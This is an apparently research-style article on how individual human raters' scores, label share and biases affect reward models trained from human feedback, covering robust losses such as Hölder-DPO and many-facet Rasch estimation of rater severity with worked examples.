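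The models can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Agreement on whether a post was hate speech was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people, where 1 is perfect. A developer who saw only the models' answers might mistake their shared tendency for reliability.

### From essays and posts to critiques

Neither study had a model read a rater's comment on an AI response. An essay grader has to judge the essay itself, whereas a model reading a critique is given a person's judgment. This should make the task easier and may reduce differences in severity. The model still has to decide how bad "a bit confusing" is, and severe and lenient models can differ on that just as essay graders do. If the literal reading that Sachdeva and Boudol describe extends to critiques, models will also underestimate polite criticism. Both points are guesses based on related tasks.

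Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, come somewhat closer, because their 17 AI judges scored machine-written news summaries. The judges' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37 with people's, and at 0.69 when the team used only the larger judges and expert raters. But the AI judges and people found different judgments hard, meaning that their ratings stayed far from what the statistical model predicted. Judging whether a summary was faithful to its article was hard in 75% of cases for the AI judges and 51% for people, while judging coherence was hard in 35% of cases for the AI judges and 57% for people. The AI judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. If the pattern holds, a model may be a poor choice for checking a lone rater's claim that a summary misstates its source, even if it understands the claim.

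The test of 49 critiques behind RM-NLHF used comments on AI responses, but it measured whether a model could match the arguments in two critiques, not how severely the model read them. HelpSteer3 would allow a direct test of severity. A researcher could delete the opening verdict from each comment, ask several models to guess it from the rest, and compare their guesses with the raters' verdicts. If a model guessed "slightly helpful" where raters had mostly written "partially helpful", the average gap could reflect the model's severity, a mismatch between the raters' verdicts and their explanations, or both. Having people guess the deleted verdicts from the same comments would separate these two effects.

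## How can one rater dominate the result, and what limits it?

If twenty people rate the same responses, each should have about a twentieth of the influence on the reward. A rater can have much more influence than that if they give a score far from everyone else's, supply a large share of the labels, or choose a response that the reward model already scores much lower than the alternative. Developers can limit these effects, mostly by giving less weight to unusual labels. This helps when those labels are mistakes, but it makes the reward worse if they come from the only careful rater.

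### Extreme scores

Suppose five raters score a response's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and give it 3, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The mean is 2.6, which is lower than four of the five scores. With a squared-error loss, each score pulls the prediction towards itself in proportion to its distance from the prediction. At 2.6, the 0 pulls down by 2.6, which balances the combined upward pull of the other four scores (0.4 + 0.4 + 1.4 + 0.4 = 2.6).

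Because the scale has ends, a single rater can shift the mean by at most the width of the scale divided by the number of raters, which is 4 / 5 = 0.8 points here. With three raters, the number in the published HelpSteer2 data, the limit is 1.33 points. That is more than the standard deviation of helpfulness scores in that dataset, which is 1.27 according to Wang and colleagues.

### A large share of the labels

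A rater can also dominate without giving a single unusual label. Suppose most raters choose a playful response over a plain one 40% of the time, and one rater chooses it 90% of the time. If this rater supplies 10% of the labels, the playful response wins 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45% of the comparisons. If the rater supplies 40% of them, it wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60%. The Bradley–Terry gap in reward changes from −0.20 to +0.41, so the reward model scores the playful response higher, although most raters choose the plain one more often.

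Checking labels one at a time won't reveal that one rater is dominating the result, because choosing a playful response is ordinary. Combining ratings of the same pair doesn't help if most pairs have only one label, as in OpenAI's summary comparisons. The developer has to know who gave each label, and can then cap the number of labels per rater or divide each label's weight by the number of labels its rater supplied.

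Giving each rater equal total weight makes each label count less the more a person labels, just as it makes each point in a long comment count less. If one person labelled 5 pairs and another labelled 500, each of the first person's labels, including any misclick, would count a hundred times as much as each of the second's. A cap per rater is a reasonable compromise because it limits the influence of the most prolific raters without inflating that of the rest.

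### Labels that contradict a confident model

The strength of a label's effect on a reward model also depends on what the model already predicts. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is −log sigmoid(g), where g is the reward of the response that the rater chose minus the reward of the other one. The slope of this loss is

d(loss)/dg = −(1 − sigmoid(g)) = −sigmoid(−g)

Training adjusts the rewards to lower the loss, so each label pushes g up with strength sigmoid(−g), the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

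Suppose the model scores response A 3 points above response B. If a rater chooses A, g is 3 and the pull is 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.047. If a rater clicks on B by mistake, g is −3 and the pull is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. The reversed label therefore pulls about 20 times as hard as the correct one, and the ratio grows quickly with the gap:

| Gap in reward | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a reversed label | Ratio |
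|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) show in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that DPO has the same weakness because its gradient contains the same factor.

The strong pull is deliberate. If one rater in 21 really prefers B, one pull of 0.953 balances twenty pulls of 0.047, and the gap settles at 3, which correctly predicts that about 95% of raters will choose A. The pull becomes a problem when the reversed labels are slips. If raters click on the wrong response 10% of the time, the gap can't settle above log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, however much better one response is. Random slips shrink the gap between the rewards, but they don't change which response has the higher reward.

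Reversed labels do much more damage when they fall on the clearest pairs. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, tested this with simulated robots instead of people. They computed preferences from a known reward, then reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference. The table shows how well a running robot performed, as a fraction of its performance when it trained on the true reward:

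| Share of pairs reversed, clearest first | Ordinary loss | Bukharin and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

When a quarter of the pairs were reversed, training with the ordinary loss almost completely failed. The proposed loss, explained below, did somewhat better, but results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

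The pull on one pair can differ from the effect on the whole reward model, since hundreds of similar pairs may pull the other way. Researchers can estimate the effect on the whole model with influence functions, which calculate how the trained model would change if one label had slightly more weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that this method can detect biased labels in preference datasets. If the dataset identifies its raters, the method could also show whether the most influential labels come mostly from one person.

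### Averages that resist outliers

Statisticians have several replacements for the mean. The median is the middle score once the scores are in order. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The Huber loss is a squared error for small errors and grows in a straight line for larger ones:

loss = ½ × error² if the error is at most k, and k × error − ½ × k² if it is larger

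With the Huber loss, a score's influence on the prediction grows with its distance from the prediction until that distance reaches k, then stays constant. If k is 1, a score 3 points away has the same influence as a score 1 point away.

The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of bad scores that can shift the result by any amount. A single bad score can do this to the mean if the scale has no upper or lower limit. The median of five scores withstands at most two bad ones, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores withstands at most one.

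HelpSteer2 uses another rule, which is to keep the three scores that are closest together. The table compares these methods on the earlier scores and on a second set, where three raters give a 4 and two give a 1:

| Method | 3, 3, 4, 3, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of the three closest scores | 3 | 4 |
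| Huber loss with k = 1 | 3 | 3.33 |

For the first set, every method except the mean gives 3. If the 0 was a slip, 3 is the better result. In the second set, suppose only the two low raters noticed a factual error. The median and the three closest scores both give 4, the same as if nobody had noticed it. The mean, the trimmed mean and the Huber loss give lower scores, which partly reflect the error.

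A high breakdown point is therefore not always an advantage. The median withstands two bad scores out of five because it gives no weight to how far they are from the others, but it also discounts two accurate scores that differ from the other three. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. A later section covers when to keep dissenting ratings.

Taking the median score for each response makes minorities of raters look smaller than they are across many responses. Suppose 20% of raters would notice an error and score the response 1, while the rest would give it a 4. With five random raters per response, the median is 1 only if at least three notice the error, which happens for about 6% of such responses. If 40% of raters would notice, it happens for about 32%. A reward model trained on these medians would learn a much smaller penalty for the error than raters' scores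 imply.

None of these averages applies directly to written critiques, and converting the critiques into numbers for each passage, as Text2Grad does, makes the problem worse. If one of three raters criticises a passage and the other two don't mention it, its scores are −1, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.33 and a median of 0. Most raters never mention most passages, so a median would erase nearly all criticism. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have tested it on real critiques.

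### How HelpSteer2 selected its ratings

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues first asked three people to rate each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the team kept only the ratings from the three who agreed most. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth must have needed the extra two.

In the example with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the team would keep the three 4s, so the dataset would show perfect agreement on the response. The response would also pass the final filter, which removed the roughly 10% of responses whose raters still differed by more than 2 points. If the first three raters had all given a 4, the team would not have asked anyone else, and the two raters who noticed the error would never have seen the response.

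The staffing company, Scale AI, also had people review every rating at least twice and removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. Together, the company and the team excluded about half of all ratings. By a rough calculation, dropping two of the five raters and applying the final filter would account for only about a fifth, so most of the exclusions probably happened during the company's checks.

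The team measured agreement at three stages with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weights make large disagreements count more, so a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
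| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this increase is real progress, because the team clarified its guidelines, for example on whether coherence should account for earlier turns of the conversation. But the improvements in the second row also included keeping the three closest raters and removing people who often disagreed, which both raise agreement even if nobody rates any better.

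Keeping only the three raters who agree most can produce a kappa of 1 even when their answers contain no information. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. At least three of them must give the same answer, so the three who agree most always agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, and only some HelpSteer2 responses had five raters, but the selection still raises kappa. The 0.791 describes how well the remaining raters agree with one another, and a new rater would probably agree with them less.

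Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the missing ratings with the help of the dataset's creators. They calculated the difference between each rater's helpfulness scores for the two responses, and found a kappa of only 0.389 for these differences. In 24% of pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

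The figures of 0.389 and 0.791 aren't directly comparable. A difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so agreement on differences is usually lower than agreement on scores. The kappa of 0.878 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2-Preference is a closer match for 0.389, because it also measures preferences between two responses. But those raters stated their preference directly instead of scoring each response, which must explain some of the gap between 0.389 and 0.878. The published figures don't show how much of it comes from filtering. Wang and colleagues partly credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference, above 0.8 in every subset, to removing outliers and pairs with high disagreement.

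A fairer check compares the combined label with a rater who had no part in it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for HelpSteer3 by setting one rater's judgment aside and testing whether strong preferences among the others predict it. But the published data include only raters the filter kept, so the one set aside is likely to agree with the others more than a new rater would. To measure reliability properly, a developer would have to keep every rating for a random sample of responses.

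### Losses that reduce the pull of suspect labels

A developer with one label per pair can't take a median, but can change the loss so that labels the model finds surprising have less effect. Bukharin and colleagues did this by adding a correction, δ, to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label:

loss = −log sigmoid(g + δ) + λ × |δ|

The correction can explain away a surprising label, so that the rewards don't have to change as much. But each unit of correction costs λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, so most labels get no correction. The best correction is

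δ = log(1/λ − 1) − g, or 0 if this is negative

If the label gets a correction, its pull on the rewards becomes exactly λ. The method therefore works much like the Huber loss, in that a label's pull grows with how surprising the label is, up to a cap. With λ = 0.1, the reversed label in the earlier example has a pull of 0.1 instead of 0.953.

Fujisawa and colleagues consider a cap insufficient, because a reversed label keeps some pull however implausible it is. They want a loss with the redescending property, where the influence of a label falls back to zero as the label becomes more extreme. They prove that ordinary DPO and four existing variants lack this property, and propose one that has it, called Hölder-DPO. If p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, the loss that they minimise in practice is, at their default setting,

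loss = −3p² + 2p³

The slope of this loss gives a pull of 6p²(1 − p)². The pull is strongest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, whether or not the label matches the model's prediction.

The table compares the three losses. Only the comparisons within a row matter, because a developer can scale all the pulls in a row up or down by changing the learning rate. The last column shows what each loss would lead the model to predict if it saw the same pair many times and 60% of the labels favoured A:

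| Loss | Pull at a gap of 0 | Correct label, gap of 3 | Reversed label, gap of 3 | Prediction for a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry or DPO | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 60% |
| Correction with λ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 93% |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.375 | 0.012 | 0.012 | Keeps rising towards 100% |

These losses suppress mistaken labels very effectively, but they also suppress genuine disagreement. With the ordinary loss, the minority's influence grows as the model becomes more confident in A, and the prediction stops at 60%. If the minority's influence stays small, the majority labels keep raising the prediction until it is nearly unanimous for A. A lower cap makes this worse, and λ = 0.1 is only an illustration.

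Both methods also depend on assumptions about the errors. Bukharin and colleagues prove that theirs recovers the true reward as the data grow, as long as the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If a fixed 5% of labels are wrong, doubling the data doubles the errors and the proof no longer applies. Fujisawa and colleagues' method can handle a fixed share of reversed labels below one half, but it assumes that an accurate model would assign a very low probability to nearly all of them. This is reasonable when one option in a pair is clearly better, but much less so when the two are close.

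### Do the robust losses work?

Bukharin and colleagues tested a DPO version of their method with Llama 2 7B on two sets of human preferences, without adding errors. The AI model Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on 800 test prompts per task. On Anthropic's dialogues, the new method won 64.1% of comparisons and ordinary DPO 59.9%. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the new method won 62.1% and ordinary DPO 57.7%. They also tested a simpler approach, training a model, removing the labels that disagreed with it and training again. It won 62.6% on the summaries but only 55.1% on the dialogues. With 800 prompts, a gap of about four points between the new method and ordinary DPO could partly be luck, though it appeared in both tasks.

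Fujisawa and colleagues mostly reversed labels on purpose, so they knew which ones were wrong. In one experiment they reversed 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Loss | Win rate with an 8-billion-parameter model | Win rate with a 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
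| Dr. DPO, an earlier robust variant | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO can also estimate what share of the labels is wrong and flag the most suspicious ones. In a test on film reviews, the team reversed 40% of the labels. At its default setting, the method estimated only 24%, though 93% of the labels it flagged had been reversed. A different setting raised the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged labels had been reversed. A developer with real data doesn't know the true share, so can't choose the setting by comparing the estimate with it.

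These experiments reversed labels at random, which makes the errors easier to handle than real ones because they have no pattern a model could learn. If a rater always prefers the longer response, a model can learn that pattern and will then no longer assign the errors a low probability.

On the same Anthropic dataset, Bukharin and colleagues' method treated 1.2% of the labels as suspect, whereas Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% were wrong. The teams used different models and settings, but a twentyfold difference suggests that neither figure measures how often raters made mistakes. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the labels that Hölder-DPO had flagged, they found many cases where a model should have refused the prompt but both responses gave the requested information. A rater can hardly choose correctly between two such responses, so calling the label "wrong" is misleading.

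Removing the flagged labels was still useful. Every loss the team tested did better on the cleaned Anthropic data, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original. GPT-4 was again the judge, so this shows that the cleaned data match GPT-4's preferences better, and possibly people's too. A developer who had people re-check the labels such a method flags would get much of the benefit without having to trust every flag.

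### Raters who exaggerate

A rater could also distort their answers on purpose to get the model they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical analysis of this, with no experiments.

One of their examples has two raters and two responses, which differ on two features. Call these detail and warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each, while response B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail, the second values only warmth, and the policy produces whichever response has the higher total value:

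| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total when the first rater pretends | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the policy produces A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the policy produces B, which the first rater prefers and the second finds worthless. Even when the developer collects only plain choices, the first rater can do this by consistently picking the colder response, because a Bradley–Terry model infers a strong preference from consistent choices.

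With more raters, the damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one strategic rater can turn a nearly ideal policy into one that is almost worthless to everybody. The rater does this by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values but that the rater's preferred response has.

Their remedy is to estimate a separate reward function for each rater and take the median of the raters' weights for every feature. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the median is 0.4, so warmth counts as good either way. If the third rater exaggerates and reports −3, the mean falls to −0.7 and the policy starts to avoid warmth, but the median stays at 0.4. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians.

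The drawback is that the median would have ignored the third rater's −3 even if it had been sincere and warm responses really did serve that person very badly. More generally, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method that never rewards dishonesty can do k times worse than the best policy. With five raters, it might achieve only a fifth of the possible benefit. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options, so fully preventing manipulation may mean letting one rater decide the result.

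The median method avoids this result by accepting a weaker goal, which allows a small incentive to lie. It also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by becoming warmer without becoming less detailed. The incentive to lie shrinks as each rater compares more pairs, and halving the limit on what a rater can gain takes about four times as many comparisons from that rater.

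Few projects have enough data to estimate a separate reward function for each rater without borrowing information from the others. In HelpSteer2, about a thousand people rated 10,681 pairs, with three raters per pair, so the average rater judged only about 32 of the published pairs, which is far too few. Raters paid by the task have little reason to care how the final model behaves, so deliberate exaggeration is probably a greater risk when a developer learns from its users or from volunteers who want to promote a cause.

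### Biases that most raters share

All of these defences flag labels that differ from other people's labels or from the predictions of a model trained on them. If most raters share a bias, the defences will flag accurate labels rather than biased ones.

Suppose a response deserves a 2, but its confident tone persuades four of five raters to give it a 3, while the fifth checks the facts and gives it a 2. The mean is 2.8. The median and the mean of the three closest scores are both 3, so these robust averages are further from the correct score than the ordinary mean. The robust losses have the same problem, because if most raters prefer confident responses, these losses reduce the influence of labels from the raters who don't.

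A shared bias can survive even if it affects only a minority of labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider what would happen if stressful or distressing work changed what raters prefer. They suggest that raters under sustained strain might favour responses that offer immediate emotional support. If a share f of all labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a response by d, the overall probability rises by

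shift = f × d

With f = 0.20 and d = 0.15, the shift is 0.03, so a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. The reward gap becomes log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Averaging more labels doesn't reduce the shift, as with any error that raters share.

Optimisation can enlarge one rater's effect. Under the ideal policy for a given reward, a reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For an illustrative β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. Real training rarely reaches this policy, so the actual change could be considerably smaller.

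Robust losses would help little here, because the extra choices of the supportive response fall on pairs where the two responses are about equally good. On such pairs the model makes no confident prediction that the labels could contradict. The affected raters needn't be unusual either, since each may choose the supportive response only slightly more often than before.

Shared working conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. The number of independent raters that would give the same precision is

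1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The correlation doesn't change the size of the shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure, since the uncertainty is about 4.6 times as large as with 1,000 independent raters.

The values of f, d and the correlation are illustrative, not measured. The paper's evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people see violent and abusive material. It is unknown whether people who compare chatbot responses are under similar strain, or whether it affects their choices.

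The proposed audit looks for changes over time instead of outliers. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's choices should drift during long sessions or after many distressing prompts, and raters with the same employer should drift together. The drift should remain after the developer accounts for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. The most direct tests need timestamps, rater IDs and a record of what each rater had recently seen. Public preference datasets seldom include all three.

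## How is a rater's severity estimated from the data?

A developer who knows which rater gave each score can start by comparing the raters' averages. A low average may mean that a rater is severe, or only that the rater had poor responses to score. Thomas Eckes gives an example in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction to the method that exam researchers use to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the responses. Eighteen trained raters scored essays by 307 people taking a test of German, on a four-level scale from 2 to 5. One rater averaged 3.48 and another 3.58, so the first looks slightly more severe, but the first also had weaker essays. Eckes estimated that for an essay of average quality, the first rater would have given 3.94 and the second only 3.32.

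A chart of each rater's scores also can't show whether a rater who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s tends to avoid extreme scores (central tendency) or received a batch of mediocre responses.

Agreement statistics avoid this problem by comparing raters only on responses that they both scored, but the result then depends on which raters are paired. Two of Eckes's raters gave the same level to 60% of the 20 essays they shared, and their scores correlated at 0.84. These were among the best results of the 14 pairs he examined. The two turned out to be the most severe of all 18 raters, so they agreed partly because they were similarly severe. One of them also shared 21 essays with a lenient rater. That pair agreed on only 24% of the essays, and the lenient rater gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements.

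Weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, also depends on how much the responses vary. Suppose two raters independently give a 7 to 90% of responses and a 6 to the rest. They agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but their kappa is 0. If nearly all the responses deserve a 7, careful raters can also have a low kappa, because the small variation in their scores is mostly noise.

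### The many-facet Rasch model

To estimate severity properly, a developer has to estimate the quality of the responses at the same time. The many-facet Rasch model does this. Georg Rasch published the original version in 1960 for test questions, and John Michael Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects the scores, such as the response, the criterion or the rater. The model describes the choice between two neighbouring categories on the scale, such as 4 and 5:

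log(P(higher category) / P(lower category)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater's severity − category threshold

The left side is the log-odds of the higher category. The response's quality raises these odds. The criterion's difficulty is included because a high score may be harder to get for coverage than for coherence. Severity is the rater's tendency to choose the lower category. It has the opposite sign to the offset in the rating equation, so a severe rater has a positive severity and a negative offset. The category threshold is the difficulty of moving up to the higher category, which may be greater from 6 to 7 than from 4 to 5.

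Suppose a scale has two categories, "acceptable" and "not acceptable", a response has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 1 − (−1) = 2, so the probability of "acceptable" is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. For a severe rater with a severity of +1, the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, so the probability is 0.50.

If the response has a quality of 3 instead, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.88. The difference between them has fallen from 38 percentage points to 10, even though the raters are as far apart in severity as before. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a lenient rater's scores can't account for this change, but the Rasch model can because it adds its terms on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit.

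The software looks for the combination of values for all the model's terms that makes the recorded scores most probable. In effect, it corrects the quality estimates for the raters' severity, then corrects the severity estimates for the quality of what each rater scored, and repeats both steps until neither set of estimates changes. No rater has to score every item, because the model uses only the scores that exist.

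In Eckes's data, the raters' severity ranged from −2.24 to 2.40, a difference of 4.64. The most lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels were therefore about e^4.64, or 100 times, those of the most severe rater. For an average essay, this amounts to a difference of 1.23 levels on a four-level scale. Training evidently doesn't guarantee similar severity, although the trained raters of English school essays mentioned earlier differed by only about 1% of the scale.

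The estimates are also uncertain. The most lenient rater gave 204 scores, and the standard error of that rater's severity was 0.15. The most severe rater gave 60, with a standard error of 0.30, so that rater's true severity could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.0. A developer with far fewer scores per rater would need shrinkage, which the next section explains.

### Central tendency and erratic raters

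In the basic model, all raters have the same thresholds. Giving each rater their own makes central tendency visible. Suppose two raters use a three-point scale and both have a severity of 0. One has thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, and the other has thresholds of −2 and 2. The table shows how often each would choose the middle category:

| Quality of the response | Thresholds −0.5 and 0.5 | Thresholds −2 and 2 |
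|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 61% |

A rater with widely spaced thresholds scores above the middle of the scale only when a response is very good. Wide spacing therefore suggests central tendency, while narrow spacing suggests that the rater prefers the extremes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe both this relationship and its opposite in their paper, but they judge their raters by the version that follows from the equation.

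The thresholds should also rise from one category to the next. When they don't, at least one category is never the most likely choice, which suggests that raters don't treat the scale as a series of steps. Agreement statistics don't always reveal this problem. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI raters' agreement on whether a post called for violence was 0.76, even though the thresholds were out of order.

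The model estimates the thresholds, so the categories don't have to be equally far apart. This would suit the verdict that opens each HelpSteer3 comment, since nobody knows whether "slightly helpful" is as far from "partially helpful" as "mostly" is from "perfectly". A developer who knew which rater wrote each comment could estimate severity from these verdicts, but not from the rest of the comment.

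Severity and thresholds describe habits that a rater applies consistently. To find raters who score erratically, analysts compare each score with the one that the model predicts:

standardised residual = (score − expected score) / standard deviation of the score under the model

Outfit is the mean of a rater's squared residuals. It should be about 1 if the rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts, and higher if the rater is erratic. Infit is a similar mean that weights each squared residual by the score's variance under the model, so scores that are harder to predict count more. Suppose a rater gives 20 scores, 19 with a squared residual of 0.8 and one with a squared residual of 16. Outfit is (19 × 0.8 + 16) / 20 = 1.56. If the outlying score was for an excellent response, whose score is easy to predict, its variance might be 0.1 when the others have 0.5. Infit is then (19 × 0.5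 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 16) / (19 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.96. A high outfit with a normal infit therefore suggests a few wild scores from an otherwise consistent rater.

By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable, though some researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. All 18 of Eckes's raters fell within the wider range, and the highest value was 1.43. So although their standards differed widely, each rater applied their own fairly consistently. Values well below 1 can also indicate a problem, because a rater who is too predictable may be avoiding the ends of the scale, giving every quality the same score or copying a colleague. A high value doesn't prove that a rater is careless, since someone who notices errors that others miss will also give surprising scores.

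### Why raters need to share responses

The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' assignments overlap enough, which is called linkage. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, part of the manual for the Facets software that Eckes used, gives an example with four raters and seven people. Raters 1 and 2 both scored the first three people, with an average of 4.97, and raters 3 and 4 both scored the other four, with an average of 4.53. Raters 3 and 4 may be more severe, or the people they scored may have been weaker. The scores can't show which, because no rater scored people from both groups.

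The two-category model makes the problem precise. Suppose group 1 raters call 73% of their responses acceptable and group 2 raters call 50% of theirs acceptable, which gives log-odds of 1 and 0. If the groups have no responses in common, all of these explanations fit the data equally well:

| Explanation | Quality, group 1 | Severity, group 1 | Quality, group 2 | Severity, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
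| Group 2 had worse responses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2 has more severe raters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 2 had better responses and much more severe raters | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, quality minus severity is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that all the values for one group can move up or down together without changing how well the model fits. The software still prints a severity for every rater, so a developer who overlooks its warning may compare raters from different groups, whose estimates aren't comparable. Comparisons within each group remain valid.

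Going back to raw scores doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming that all raters are equally severe, as in the first row (Winsteps, *Subset detection = Yes*). A developer who assigned responses at random could instead assume that both groups got equally good responses on average, as in the second row. Winsteps suggests trying both assumptions when it is too late to collect more ratings. It also suggests checking for gaps while rating is still going on, when moving a few raters between groups can close them.

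The German test needed little extra scoring to connect its raters. Two raters scored each essay, and Eckes had one person also score two of the essays scored by each of the other 17 raters. Without this person, the raters would have split into three unconnected groups. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* describes another approach, the linkage set, which is a collection of responses that most or all raters score.

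A single shared response is enough to connect two groups, but the connection can be very weak. If the noise in one score is typically 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two raters' scores for one response is typically off by 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 points, which could easily hide a real difference in severity. Averaging over 25 shared responses reduces the error to about 0.23 points.

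PRISM has almost no linkage, so estimating its participants' severity requires assuming that they got equally good responses on average. That assumption is doubtful because participants chose what to ask.

### The summary ratings reanalysed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used this model in their reanalysis of OpenAI's summary evaluations, mentioned earlier. The 15 trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The dataset has 6,312 ratings and covers 19 systems, including human-written summaries and a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. The paper gives 639 as both the number of summaries and the number of articles, so the number of summaries is uncertain.

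The data included 371 summaries that at least two people had scored. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to the large number of 7s. This is probably part of the explanation, since two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. But their accuracy scores differed by more than one point in 22.6% of cases, so some of the disagreement was substantial.

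The Rasch model identified raters 2, 6 and 8 as consistently lenient and raters 4, 10 and 12 as mostly severe. The three severe raters also stand out in a simple chart of the scores because they gave fewer 7s than the others. Rater 10 had very widely spaced thresholds for many systems, a sign of central tendency, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend examining this rater's work more closely.

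Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the systems in three ways. By raw mean, the best AI model was T5, followed by a model trained to imitate news summaries and then by a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. Using a related statistical model without rater terms moved the human-feedback model up to second place. Adding the rater terms produced the ranking described earlier, in which this model and a smaller one trained with human feedback took the top two places. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, particularly rater 10, had lowered the larger model's scores.

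### Does the new ranking hold up?

The main doubt about the ranking is that, as noted earlier, separate fits for the 19 systems may not share a zero point. Suppose two systems each have a quality of 1, but one was scored by lenient raters with a severity of −1 and the other by severe raters with a severity of +1. The log-odds are then 2 and 0. If each fit treats the average severity of its own raters as 0, as Eckes did, the estimated qualities are also 2 and 0. The leniently rated system still looks better, so the separate fits haven't removed the bias that the analysis is meant to correct. The paper doesn't specify how the zero points were set. Before comparing two separately fitted scales, Sachdeva and Boudol shifted one so that both gave the same difficulty for one question.

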